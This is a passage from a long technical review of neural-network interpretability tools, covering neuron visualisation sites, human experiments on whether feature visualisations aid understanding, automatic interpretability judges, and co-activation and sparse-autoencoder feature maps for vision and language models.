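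Some of the neurons revealed offensive associations. One linked the Middle East with terrorism, and another was active for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI suggests that inspecting neurons could reveal such problems before people use a model. But it can't show that a model is free of them, because not everything a model has learned has its own neuron. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP often correctly identified their own photographs as coming from San Francisco, but they never found a neuron for the city. They suspect the information is spread over a combination of neurons, so a page for a single neuron wouldn't reveal it.

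### Changing the scene

*Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presents Perturber, a website where users change the input to a neural network. The input is a computer-generated 3D scene with a dog or a vehicle in it. Users can turn the object, light it differently, swap the background, blur the fur or morph the dog into a cat, and can combine more than 20 such changes. After each change, InceptionV1 processes the new picture in the browser. Activation maps for a selection of neurons update immediately, next to a feature visualisation of each neuron.

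A scene like this makes it possible to change one thing at a time, which photographs rarely allow. When Sietzen and colleagues gave the dog a cat's fur but kept its shape, the network classified it as a breed of cat, but it didn't switch to cats when they changed only the shape. They also cut the picture into squares and shuffled them. A neuron in mixed4b that responds to dog faces turned to the left was still active on squares that contained parts of the face, and the network still identified dog breeds in grids of up to seven by seven squares. A label such as "dog face turned left" would not have predicted the neuron's response to the shuffled squares. The neuron seems to respond largely to the contrast around the mouth.

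The same approach could help with the invented neuron that responds to dog faces and carpets. Users can upload their own 3D models, so someone who suspected that the neuron responds to carpets could load a carpet model and watch the activation map. The main weakness is that generated scenes look different from photographs. A neuron that responds to real carpets might not respond to a generated one because the pile looks too regular, so a missing response is only weak evidence that the neuron doesn't respond to carpets.

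Perturber can also show the ordinary InceptionV1 beside a version trained further on adversarial examples, or on photographs repainted in various artistic styles. The further training starts from the ordinary network's weights, so Sietzen and colleagues expect a given neuron, such as neuron 222 of mixed4a, to have much the same role in each network. When they removed the dog's texture in one test, the ordinary network classified the image as "piggy bank", while the one trained on adversarial examples classified it as "Siberian husky".

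Five machine learning researchers tried Perturber. Three were surprised that the network trained on adversarial examples was so sensitive to zooming or rotating, and two noticed that it was also sensitive to changes in the background. Two of the five had helped design the tool and a third joined the project later, so their praise for it is weak evidence. But Sietzen and colleagues also tested the observations on a different network, ResNet-50. With misleading backgrounds, the version trained on adversarial examples recognised 12.3% of objects, barely more than the 11.1% expected from guessing, while the ordinary version recognised 22.3%. For three of the four 3D models, rotating the object also changed the class scores more in the version trained on adversarial examples than in the ordinary one.

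These measurements support what the users saw, though part of the gap in the first test may arise because training on adversarial examples often makes a network less accurate on ordinary photographs. A fair comparison would use each network's accuracy with the original backgrounds as the baseline.

Most of the users' discoveries in the study, however, came from watching the network's answers, which they could have done without seeing any activations. One user found the feature visualisations hard to interpret at times and suggested adding real photographs. Perturber also shows only preselected groups of neurons, many from families that researchers had identified in InceptionV1. Sietzen and colleagues note that finding the neurons that a change affects can take a long time. A map that coloured every neuron by how much its activation changed could help. One run of the network already produces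 all the activations this would need.

### Ready-made pictures or a live network

Perturber computes activations live because nobody can prepare them for every possible scene. Its feature visualisations don't depend on the scene, so Sietzen and colleagues made them in advance. They used two methods to visualise 5,808 neurons at up to 17 stages of training, which produced about 300,000 images and took a month on two graphics processors. NeuroCartography prepares everything except the cascade's input. Its clusters, map and patches for all 1,000 classes took less than a day to compute on a much more powerful machine.

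Pictures made in advance load immediately and are the same for everyone, which helps when two people want to discuss a neuron. But users can't change many of the choices behind them. For example, a user of NeuroCartography can't replace ImageNet with other photographs or use 500 top images instead of 200, even though the clusters may depend on these choices.

Several newer tools for image models generate visualisations on demand instead of storing them in a gallery. *asanAI* (2025) runs in the browser and lets people build and train their own networks without writing code. It makes synthetic images for the neurons a user chooses and updates its displays after every batch of training, using colours to show which weights have just risen or fallen. A stored gallery would quickly go out of date because the network changes every few seconds. However, results are harder to share because another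 person's network will have different neurons.

*Prisma* (2025) is a code library for researchers. It supports more than 75 versions of pretrained models, including vision transformers and video models, whereas NeuroCartography and Perturber were both built around InceptionV1. It can store the activations from any run. Its hooks, which let a program access activations during a run, allow experiments that the older tools don't offer, such as switching off a neuron while the network processes a real photograph. Users have to write these experiments themselves, and there is no shared page where others can see the results.

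Written descriptions are another addition. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to explain the neurons of vision models over several rounds.

The older design is still in use. Devkar's *Inception V1 Microscope*, from 2026, covers 5,804 neurons, with a synthetic image and ten top photographs for each. Every photograph appears both whole and cropped to the region that activated the neuron, which is especially useful for the deeper layers. Youngjin Shin's playground, named *Feature Visualization* after the 2017 article, has synthetic images for over 1,500 units of the same network. It also includes images made for single positions and for combinations of units. Neuronpedia applies the same design to the learned features of language models.

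## Do these tools help people understand neurons?

Suppose the photographs that most excite a neuron all show dogs on lawns, but the neuron responds only to the dogs. Someone who looks at them might see this real pattern and wrongly conclude that the neuron detects lawns. They would still do well at guessing which of two new photographs excites the neuron, as long as most dogs in the dataset are on lawns. To discover the mistake, someone would have to cover the grass and check whether the activation changes.

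People who see a pattern may not be able to predict a neuron's response to a new image, and those who can may still be unable to predict the effect of a change. Researchers have tested all three abilities, mostly with paid online workers.

### Seeing a pattern

Park and colleagues tested whether people recognise the groups of neurons that NeuroCartography finds. Each question showed example patches for six neurons. Usually five came from one cluster and the sixth, the intruder, was a random neuron from the rest of the network, but in some questions all six were random. Participants knew that a question contained either a group of three to five related neurons or no group. They selected the neurons that seemed to belong together, if any, and wrote a short label for the group.

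244 workers made 3,374 judgements on 99 sets of six neurons, about 34 per set. NeuroCartography supplied 43% of the sets, the researchers picked another 43% by hand, and 14% were random.

| | Automatic clusters | Hand-picked clusters | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated neuron wrongly included | 11.8% | 6.1% | 30.6% |
| Area under the curve | 0.91 | 0.97 | n/a |
| Similarity between people's labels | 0.51 | 0.59 | n/a |

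For the second row, Park and colleagues calculated the share of workers who included each neuron. The area under the curve is the chance that a true member of a cluster has a higher share than an intruder, and guessing would give 0.5. For the third row, they compared labels using a language model that scores "dots" and "round objects" as similar even though the words differ. Labels for different clusters had an average similarity of 0.30.

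These results show that most of the automatic clusters make sense to people, but workers also saw groups in the random sets, which had none. If 30.6% is the share of all the neurons shown, and workers who saw a group selected three to five of the six, they saw a group in roughly 37% to 61% of those sets.

The test was also fairly easy. The intruder could come from anywhere in the network, so it could be a texture neuron among five dog neurons, which anyone would notice. A cat-face neuron from the same layer would be a harder test of whether the clusters are as precise as they look. A worker who selects nothing can't wrongly include the intruder, and the area under the curve leaves such workers out, so neither number measures how often people saw no group in a real cluster.

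More importantly, the workers saw clusters as rows of patches and never saw the two-dimensional map or used the interface. The map depends on the neurons' embeddings, which the clustering doesn't use. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (2022) comes closer to testing a map, because it formed its groups by clustering neuron embeddings. Workers saw nine patches per neuron, again with an intruder, and recognised the groups well even when the neurons came from different networks or different stages of training. This result supports the embeddings, but not the two-dimensional view of them that users see.

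Some studies only ask for an opinion, which can't be marked right or wrong. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 people looked at pictures for neurons and learned features and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. A "yes" is weak evidence, because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons.

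### Predicting the response to a new photograph

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used a task with a right answer. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly excite a neuron of InceptionV1 and nine that excite it least, along with two new photographs, one from each extreme. They had to pick the new photograph that excites the neuron. The reference images were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images made with the 2017 method.

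In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% of the time with synthetic images. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. If people guess whenever they don't know the answer, these results mean that they knew it 84% of the time with photographs and 64% of the time with synthetic images. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were certain more often.

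A second experiment with 23 people found a larger gap, 91% against 72%. When people saw only one exciting image and no unexciting ones, the scores fell to 73% for a photograph and 64% for a synthetic image. Tools such as Perturber that show one synthetic image per neuron therefore use the least helpful of these formats.

People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, and neurons that researchers had picked for their clear pictures were only slightly easier than random ones. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised that people found the right answer at all.

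Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the two images in the middle were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network treats natural images, and that synthetic images were supposed to be more precise because they don't have to look natural. That is a fair answer if the goal is prediction. But in the example of the dogs on lawns, a participant can still match one lawn to another and get the right answer for the wrong reason.

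### Ruling out the wrong photograph

Participants can also succeed by working out what a neuron does not respond to. If the unexciting images all show corn and one of the two new photographs shows corn, the answer must be the other one. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants said the unexciting images were important to them.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They kept the unexciting images but replaced the exciting ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around number 25,000 of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for neurons of ResNet-50 and 53.6% for those of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

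So part of the score in this kind of task doesn't depend on understanding what excites a neuron, and that part varies by network. Colin and colleagues note that this can change which network looks easier to understand. In an earlier study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer was further above its own baseline, by about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

The new order is also uncertain. The difference between the two baselines alone has a margin of error of about 3 points, which is as large as the transformer's new lead. Subtracting the baselines may also overcorrect, since people who can see what excites a neuron have less need to rule anything out.

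### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

The earlier study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to test whether larger networks have neurons that are easier to understand. They might, because they have more neurons and could use a separate one for each thing they represent. The study compared nine networks, from InceptionV1 to ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million weights, about 13 times as many as InceptionV1. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The study tested 84 random neurons from each network, with 30 people per neuron.

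Network size made no practical difference. With photographs as references, all nine networks scored around 80%, and the newest designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped newer networks would be easier to understand. It is mildly reassuring about the tools, because researchers built them around a network known for its clear neurons, and random neurons in other networks were only a little harder to understand.

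However, the scores depend heavily on the choice of photographs. The two photographs in the middle had come from the very top and bottom of each neuron's ranking. When the researchers chose less extreme photographs for two networks, starting at the 99th percentile of activation, scores fell sharply, and with synthetic references they fell almost to chance. Neurons that had been easy with the most extreme photographs were not reliably easy with the others.

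People's ability to predict a neuron's response had already dropped a lot at the 99th percentile, which in ImageNet's training set is around the 12,800th image in the ranking. NeuroCartography builds its map from each neuron's top 200 images, which all rank far above that point.

The harder task would be unfair if a neuron had two separate kinds of response, one in the reference images and another in the new photographs. To check for this, the researchers looked for a second peak in the neurons' activations. They found only a smooth decline, which they took as a sign that the task was fair.

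But a smooth decline in activation doesn't rule out a change in what the images show. The activations of the invented neuron for dog faces and carpets also decline smoothly, yet at the 99th percentile about two thirds of its photographs show carpets. Participants who had seen only dog faces would not know to expect carpets. That may make the task unfair for some questions, but it is the right test of how much top images reveal about a neuron's ordinary behaviour.

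### Predicting the effect of a change

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim that synthetic images show what causes a neuron to activate. They took a photograph that strongly excites a neuron and made two copies, covering a 90-by-90-pixel square, about a sixth of the picture, in each. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the neuron more. For a neuron that responds to dog faces, that would be the copy in which the face is visible.

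The test used 18 neurons of InceptionV1 and five sets of reference images, with 50 online workers for each set. The last two rows of the table are for simple rules that don't use any information about the neuron.

| What the choice was based on | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or photographs and synthetic images together | 66–67% |
| No reference images | 60% |
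| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: cover the area with less variation | 63% |

The reference images helped people only slightly. Assuming that people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it a third of the time with the images and a fifth of the time without them. Someone who never looked at the neuron's images and always kept the main object visible would have done almost as well.

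Synthetic images did no better than photographs here, although being able to leave out background such as the lawn should have helped them. Photographs lost the large lead they had in the earlier task. This fits the suspicion that the lead came partly from backgrounds, which help people match one photograph to another but not decide which part of a photograph matters. This is only a plausible reading, because the two experiments used different neurons.

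*Feature Visualization* had suggested that people look at synthetic images and photographs together, but the combination didn't help either. Blurring everything in the reference photographs except the most important area also didn't help. This is slight evidence that heat overlays may not help, since they also work by showing people which area matters.

Carelessness alone doesn't explain the workers' scores, because two of the researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher on the same test. But some of the questions may have been nearly unanswerable. The difference in activation between the two copies varied widely, and people tended to do better when it was large. A square is also crude, because it can't cover a dog's fur without also hiding its shape. Changes like those in Perturber, which can swap the fur alone, would make a more precise test.

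Newer visualisations may help more than the 2017 method. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 174 people, including a group that saw no visualisation. Both the type of visualisation and the network affected how often people chose correctly.

### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks, to stop people from finding the answer by elimination. Participants saw a MACO image, nine top photographs and a heat map for each photograph. They either clicked where they expected a response in a new photograph, or wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The items were learned features from sparse autoencoders, not neurons, and came from six vision transformers. The analysis covers 377 people and about 13,400 responses.

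The score for a click depends on the share of pixels in the new photograph's heat map that are cooler than the clicked one. A pixel of average heat scores 50, the hottest 100 and the coldest 0. Suppose 80% of the pixels are below average because the feature is active only in one small area. A click on a pixel hotter than 95% of the others scores 87.5, because 95% is three quarters of the way from 80% to 100%. A click on a pixel hotter than only 40% of them scores 25, because 40% is halfway from 0% to 80%.

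| Network | Clicks | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (trained on labelled images) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (trained on labelled images) | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The four general-purpose models at the bottom all did worse than ViT-B, which is about the same size. The last column is more worrying for users of interactive tools, because people were most confident about DINOv2, the network whose features they located worst and described least consistently. Researchers browsing a map have only their own confidence to go by unless they test their guesses.

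The score of 50 is a mathematical chance level, not the score of people who saw no explanation. In the experiment with covered squares, people without any reference images scored above chance, probably because they guessed that the main object matters. Someone who always clicked on the main object would probably also score above 50 here, so the absolute scores may make every network look better than it is.

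Colin and colleagues also found that features active in small areas were easier to understand. Across the six networks, the correlation between this property and the click score was 0.91. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* found no similar relationship among individual neurons. The new result compares averages for only six networks, so it may not help anyone choose between two features of the same network.

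Thorough tests of this kind are slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people looked at five top images for a learned feature, worked out what it responded to, and then predicted whether its activation on other images would be low, medium or high. Testing only two features, one for bare tree branches and one for water, took participants 25 minutes on average.

### Machines as judges

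*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* estimates that testing every neuron of InceptionV1 with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. The paper's data are public, partly to help others develop automatic judges.

The simplest automatic judge measures how similar two images look and picks the new photograph that is closer to the reference images that excite the neuron. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) repeated the human trials with such a judge. The judge's choices matched people's on the early layers of ResNet-50, where neurons respond to colours and textures, but were less accurate on later layers. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, introduced a more successful score, also based on visual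 similarity. The project website, Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, shows that the score reproduces the human ranking of the nine networks.

The value of agreement with people depends on the task they did. If the human ranking depends partly on ruling out the wrong photograph, a score that reproduces it may have the same bias. An easy way to check would be to run the automatic judge with uninformative reference images, as Colin and colleagues did with people.

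Other automatic measures are meant to predict what people see. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes how clear a neuron's example images are, how similar two neurons' examples are, and whether the examples show several unrelated things. It compared these measures with human judgements and reports that they often did better than the human participants. They could therefore be useful for sorting thousands of neurons before people inspect them. But they only measure whether the examples form a pattern, so a neuron that responds most strongly to dog faces and less strongly to carpets could still score as clear.

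When Zhou and colleagues compared their diffusion method with older ones, two language models rated the pictures alongside the four people, without knowing which method had made each picture. Both models gave the new method the highest score, as the people did, but the models and the people judged only how clear the pictures were.

For language models' own features, the usual test is closer to prediction. In one protocol in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), an AI judge reads an explanation and a document, then rates how well each token fits the explanation, up to 9 for the strongest possible instance. The paper is about shortcuts in the data for such tests. One control for any such test is to give the judge the explanation of a different feature. If the score barely drops, the judge is relying on something other than the explanation.

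### What experts do with the pictures

Researchers who rely on these pictures can object that the experiments are nothing like their work. In the test with covered squares, participants took 4 to 9 seconds per question and couldn't run their own tests. Olah and colleagues, by contrast, study single neurons at length. Borowski and colleagues describe this as a "natural science" approach, in which researchers study a network closely and make claims that they hold until evidence refutes them. Under this approach, a picture is useful if it suggests a hypothesis worth testing, even if most first guesses are wrong.

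This is a good defence of how researchers studied the curve neurons and found that a baseball can make a network misclassify a whale as a shark. In both cases, they started with pictures and then ran experiments. Experts did no better than other people in Borowski and colleagues' task, but they couldn't run experiments, so that result doesn't count against the defence either. However, the defence covers only neurons that someone later tests, which leaves out most of the neurons in tools like NeuroCartography.

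Another reply is that a neuron may be the wrong thing to test. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* assumes that each thing a network detects has its own neuron, but acknowledges that networks may instead spread information over many neurons. *Sparks of Explainability* suggests repeating its experiment with meaningful combinations of neurons. If so, low scores reflect a problem with neurons more than with the pictures.

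### How to test a map

A fair test of a co-activation map would measure how well it helps people find related neurons. For example, researchers could give people one watermark neuron and ask them to find the others in InceptionV1 within 20 minutes. One group would use the map. Another would use a plain list of neurons showing the same patches as the map, sorted by how many top images each neuron shares with the starting neuron. A third would use the list in random order. The researchers would count how many watermark neurons each group found and how many of its choices were wrong.

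The important comparison is between the map and the sorted list, which contains the same information about which neurons are related without the distortions of flattening. To justify its second dimension, the map would have to help people more than the list does. It might do so on a different task, such as noticing an unexpected group. The watermark neurons stood out on the map in this way, and nobody would have thought to sort a list by similarity to a watermark neuron before knowing that there was one.

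## What changes when the map shows learned features instead of neurons?

A co-activation map has only one point for neuron 55 of mixed4e, a polysemantic neuron that responds to both cats and cars. If neuron 55 shares half of its top images with a cat neuron and the other half with a car neuron, its Jaccard similarity to each is 0.33, while the cat and car neurons share no top images. If these were the only three neurons, the map could accurately put neuron 55 halfway between the other two. On a map of thousands of neurons, the space between cats and cars may already contain neurons for sofas or street signs, and neuron 55 would look related to those. If the algorithm puts it beside the cat neurons instead, the map doesn't show that it also responds to cars.

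Park and colleagues acknowledge that NeuroCartography cannot split a neuron that responds to several concepts and group each part with the neurons it resembles. They leave this to future work. Many researchers, mostly working on language models, have since tried to avoid the problem by inspecting a sparse autoencoder's learned features instead of neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates meanings

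For each token, a language model keeps a vector of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model has to represent many more concepts than this vector has numbers, so each number contributes to several concepts. A single entry of the vector is therefore at least as hard to interpret as neuron 55.

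A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each vector **x** as a sum of a few items from a long list. Its first half, the encoder, computes an activation for every item. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from these activations:

$$\mathbf{z}=\max(0,\;W_e\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_e)\qquad\qquad\hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_d\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

Each entry of **z** is the activation of one learned feature, and each column of *W<sub>d</sub>* is that feature's direction, the vector it adds when it is active. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

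$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

over a large collection of vectors from the model, whose own weights stay fixed. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero for any given token. Some versions count the active features instead of adding up their activations.

Take a layer with only two neurons and a list of three learned features: "car" with direction (1, 0), "cat" with direction (0.6, 0.8) and "dog" with direction (0, 1). The first neuron responds to cars and cats, and the second to dogs and cats, so both are polysemantic. Suppose a photograph gives **x** = (3, 4). The decoder can rebuild this exactly from "cat" at 5, or from "car" at 3 and "dog" at 4. The penalty is 5*λ* in the first case and 7*λ* in the second, so training favours "cat". Here is an encoder that finds this answer:

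$$\max\left(0,\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\2.5&2.5\\-1.33&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\-12.5\\0\end{pmatrix}\right)\approx\begin{pmatrix}0\\5\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

On a map of features, "cat", "car" and "dog" would each get their own point. But a photograph containing a car at 3 and a dog at 4 gives the same vector as a cat, so the encoder wrongly detects a cat. A fainter cat gives (1.5, 2), and the encoder detects nothing, because the constant −12.5 keeps its output from rising above zero. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which makes exact collisions much less likely. Even so, *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which many learned features still had several unrelated meanings or were of low quality.

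The lists are also long. Chen and colleagues use a public autoencoder from Google DeepMind for the language model Gemma 2 9B. It turns each vector of 3,584 numbers into 131,072 features, about 37 times as many.

### Three ways for features to be close

Two learned features can be close on a map because they have similar directions, because people or language models have described them in similar words, or because they tend to be active together. These three measures of closeness can produce very different maps.

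Suppose three features respond to "Monday", "Tuesday" and "meeting", with directions (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The first number might represent what the days of the week have in common. In 10,000 sentences, the "Monday" and "Tuesday" features are each active in 100, but they are active together in only two. The "meeting" feature is active in 60 sentences, 40 of which also activate the "Monday" feature.

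| Pair | Cosine similarity of directions | Jaccard similarity of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Monday and meeting | 0 | 0.33 |

A map based on directions puts "Monday" next to "Tuesday", while a map based on co-activation puts it next to "meeting". The directions for the two days have a cosine of 0.64, which is very high for real features, since two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02. The two features therefore change the model's vector in similar ways and probably have partly interchangeable effects on later layers, even if they don't appear in the same sentence. A map based on feature descriptions would probably also put the two days together, but it would depend on who or what wrote the descriptions.

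Training a sparse autoencoder also changes which features can be co-active. If a car feature with activation 3 and a dog feature with activation 4 always appeared together, a single feature for the combination would reduce the sparsity penalty from 7*λ* to 5*λ*. Features that would always be active together therefore tend to merge. A co-activation map of neurons has groups of near-duplicates, such as the dog-face neurons 460 and 483 of mixed4c. We should expect a map of learned features to have fewer of these groups and more pairs like "Monday" and "meeting", which overlap but can each occur without the other.

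### Do features that fire together lie together?

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li and colleagues compared co-activation measures and found that groups of features based on co-activation matched groups based on direction far better than chance. A simple classifier also predicted a feature's co-activation group from its direction far better than chance, so closeness in co-activation is related to closeness in direction.

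The relationship may still be weak, because with thousands of features even weak agreement is easy to distinguish from chance. The groups were also broad, and Li and colleagues measured co-activation over blocks of 256 tokens, which is long enough for a timetable to mention both Monday and Tuesday. The result supports using directions to find the general region of a topic, but not to identify which features fire in the same sentence.

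Matthew Clarke, Hardik Bhatnagar and Joseph Bloom looked for smaller groups in *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (2024). Their graph strongly links two features in the same layer if the Jaccard similarity of their activity is high. Some features formed tight communities, and others formed a hub with spokes, as a general "dog" feature might with features for separate breeds. The groups became smaller and less dense when the autoencoder had more features, so some of the structure in such a graph comes from the number of features rather than from the language model.

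A related study by Daniel Balcells and colleagues, also from 2024, linked features in adjacent layers. Some features passed from one layer to the next largely unchanged, while others behaved roughly like logical combinations of earlier ones.

### A graph of a biology textbook

In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) built the closest thing to a co-activation map for learned features. They ran a biology textbook through a Gemma 2 model and used public autoencoders with about 65,000 features for each of two neighbouring layers.

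Before drawing the map, they removed most of the features, since many respond to punctuation, formatting or the general style of textbooks. They compared each feature's activity on the biology book with its activity on a history textbook and a geology textbook. They kept a feature if it was well represented in the biology book, more typical of it than of the other two, or concentrated in particular chapters. They then checked the evidence for each remaining feature, whose concept had to be visible in the text, belong to biology and be distinctive compared with the other books.

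A feature counts as present in a sentence if its highest activation there exceeds a threshold, which differs between features. It counts as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it is present in any sentence there. The strength of the link between two features is the Jaccard similarity of the sets of text units in which they are present, and the graph keeps only each feature's strongest links.

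The similarity between two features depends heavily on the unit of text used to measure it. If a "lung" feature occurs only in the first sentence of a paragraph and an "oxygen" feature only in the fourth, their similarity is 0 when measured over sentences and 1 when measured over paragraphs. Over whole chapters, any two features that occur only in the chapter on breathing have a similarity of 1.

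Winnicki and colleagues then checked whether the graph reflects the organisation of the book. They kept the layout of the sentence-level graph fixed and shaded it by how active the features were in each chapter. Activity for the chapters on inheritance, biotechnology, hormones and breathing was concentrated in different regions. Activity for four subchapters on breathing overlapped within one region but peaked at different places. The graphs based on sentences and paragraphs matched the chapters and subchapters best, which is reassuring because a graph based on whole chapters could match the chapters almost by definition.

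There are two reasons for caution. First, the filter could keep a feature because it was concentrated in particular chapters, which made the remaining features more likely to separate the chapters. Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge that the filter used chapter information, though they didn't use it to arrange the graph. Second, the book is organised by topic. The words "lung" and "trachea" also occur in the same sentences, so a graph of ordinary nouns might reproduce the chapters just as well. Comparing the two graphs would show how much the features add.

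Winnicki and colleagues drew a second graph, with arrows from features in one layer to features in the next. It uses a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the next layer's vector instead of rebuilding its own input. For a selected sentence, an arrow appears when the earlier feature, the later feature and a transcoder unit connecting them are all active. These arrows are better evidence of a connection than co-occurrence, but they are still estimates. Winnicki and colleagues say their most important next step is to better measure how much one feature contributes to another.

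The links in both graphs have written labels. A program proposes each label based on sentences in which the relationship appears, much as other programs describe single features. The labels address a weakness of maps, which show that two things are close but not why. An interactive browser lets users follow the links beyond the paper's examples. However, Winnicki and colleagues don't report testing whether people agree with the labels, and it is easy to write a plausible phrase for almost any two biological terms.

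### What replaces image patches?

For a language model, the counterpart of an image patch is a text excerpt. A program finds the texts where a feature's activation peaks highest, much as it does with photographs, then shows a short excerpt around each peak and shades the tokens by activation. A feature for days of the week might have "Monday" highlighted in one excerpt and "Friday" in the next.

Like a heat overlay on a photograph, the shading doesn't show what caused the activation. In most language models, any earlier word can affect the vector at a token, so the cause may be outside the excerpt. For example, a feature might fire on "bank" only in texts about rivers. If the word "river" is three sentences earlier, a short excerpt would leave it out, and the feature would look like a detector for the word "bank".

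The AI company Anthropic published an early browser of this kind with *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a study of a very small language model whose single layer had 512 neurons. Users could open each learned feature to see text excerpts, as well as the next tokens it made more likely. The tokens show an effect of the feature, whereas the excerpts only show when it is active. The article also included a single map of features from lists of different sizes, made by applying UMAP to the features' directions.

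In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with lists of up to 34 million features. It also mapped the neighbourhoods around selected features, again based on directions. The neighbours of a Golden Gate Bridge feature included features for other things associated with San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Golden State Warriors basketball team. The map didn't use co-occurrence, though it looks as if it did, since the bridge and Alcatraz often appear in the same texts.

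Neuronpedia has since become a shared reference for researchers who didn't train their own autoencoders. For Gemma 2 2B alone, it covers about 65,000 features in each of 26 layers, or 1.7 million in total, with a page and a machine-written description for each. Other programs can query it. Users can search with a word or phrase for features whose descriptions have a similar meaning, measured by the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. They therefore don't need to know which feature to open, whereas users of OpenAI's Microscope had to know which neuron to open. Inaccurate descriptions make the search less reliable.

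Explorers for vision models have kept most of the older displays. Synthetic images, top photographs and heat maps all work for learned features because a feature, like a neuron, has an activation at each position in an image. Colin and colleagues used all three displays in their tests.

### Choosing features by description

Yan and colleagues built SAE Semantic Explorer on the view that people should look at features for concepts they care about rather than at everything at once. The user loads a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories. For each layer of Gemma 2 2B, the tool searches Neuronpedia for features whose descriptions have a similarity above 0.5 to one of the concepts. It then positions those features by the similarity of their directions, not their descriptions.

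The tool shows the selected features on a UMAP map and in a ball mapper graph beside it. To make this graph, a program picks some features as centres and draws a ball of a fixed radius around each, until every feature is in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and the program links balls that share a feature, as TopoAct does with clusters. By default, the program shrinks balls until no node has more than five features.

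Two features for music albums were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP map separated them. The graph kept them in one node. Another node contained features for sugar, honey and bees, on the border between food and animals.

In the graph, unlike in a map of points, one item can belong to several groups. Using such a graph for neurons could partly solve the problem of neuron 55. If its embedding were close enough to those of both the cat neurons and the car neurons, it would be in one ball with the cat neurons and another with the car neurons, and the link between the balls would show users that something connects cats and cars.

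Searching by description can also go wrong. When Yan and colleagues searched for "fox", the tool consistently returned features for Fox News, and their nearest neighbour was a feature for "wolf". They present this as a sign that relationships between meanings persist across layers. The model may keep some of the animal sense of "Fox", but the "wolf" feature could also be about television, since Wolf Blitzer is a well-known American news presenter. Reading the feature's text excerpts would show which explanation is right. Yan and colleagues name the quality of the descriptions as a key limitation.

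The map also changes from layer to layer. Features for everyday concepts formed one dense group in the early layers, two large clusters in the middle layers and a more mixed arrangement later. The researchers suggest that the model moves from general representations to specialised ones and then combines them. The evidence for this is weak, since gaps on a UMAP map are unreliable and their own graph showed many small clusters in the middle layers instead of two large ones.

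### A map of financial concepts

Chen and colleagues started from the same 131,072 features but put only 7,278 of them, about 6%, on their map. They defined 46 topics, such as "monetary policy" and "risk aversion", and had a language model write short example texts for each. They ran these texts through Gemma 2 9B and assigned each feature to the topic for which it was strongly and selectively active. These topic labels serve a specific purpose and replace general descriptions, many of which concern things like recipes and sports.

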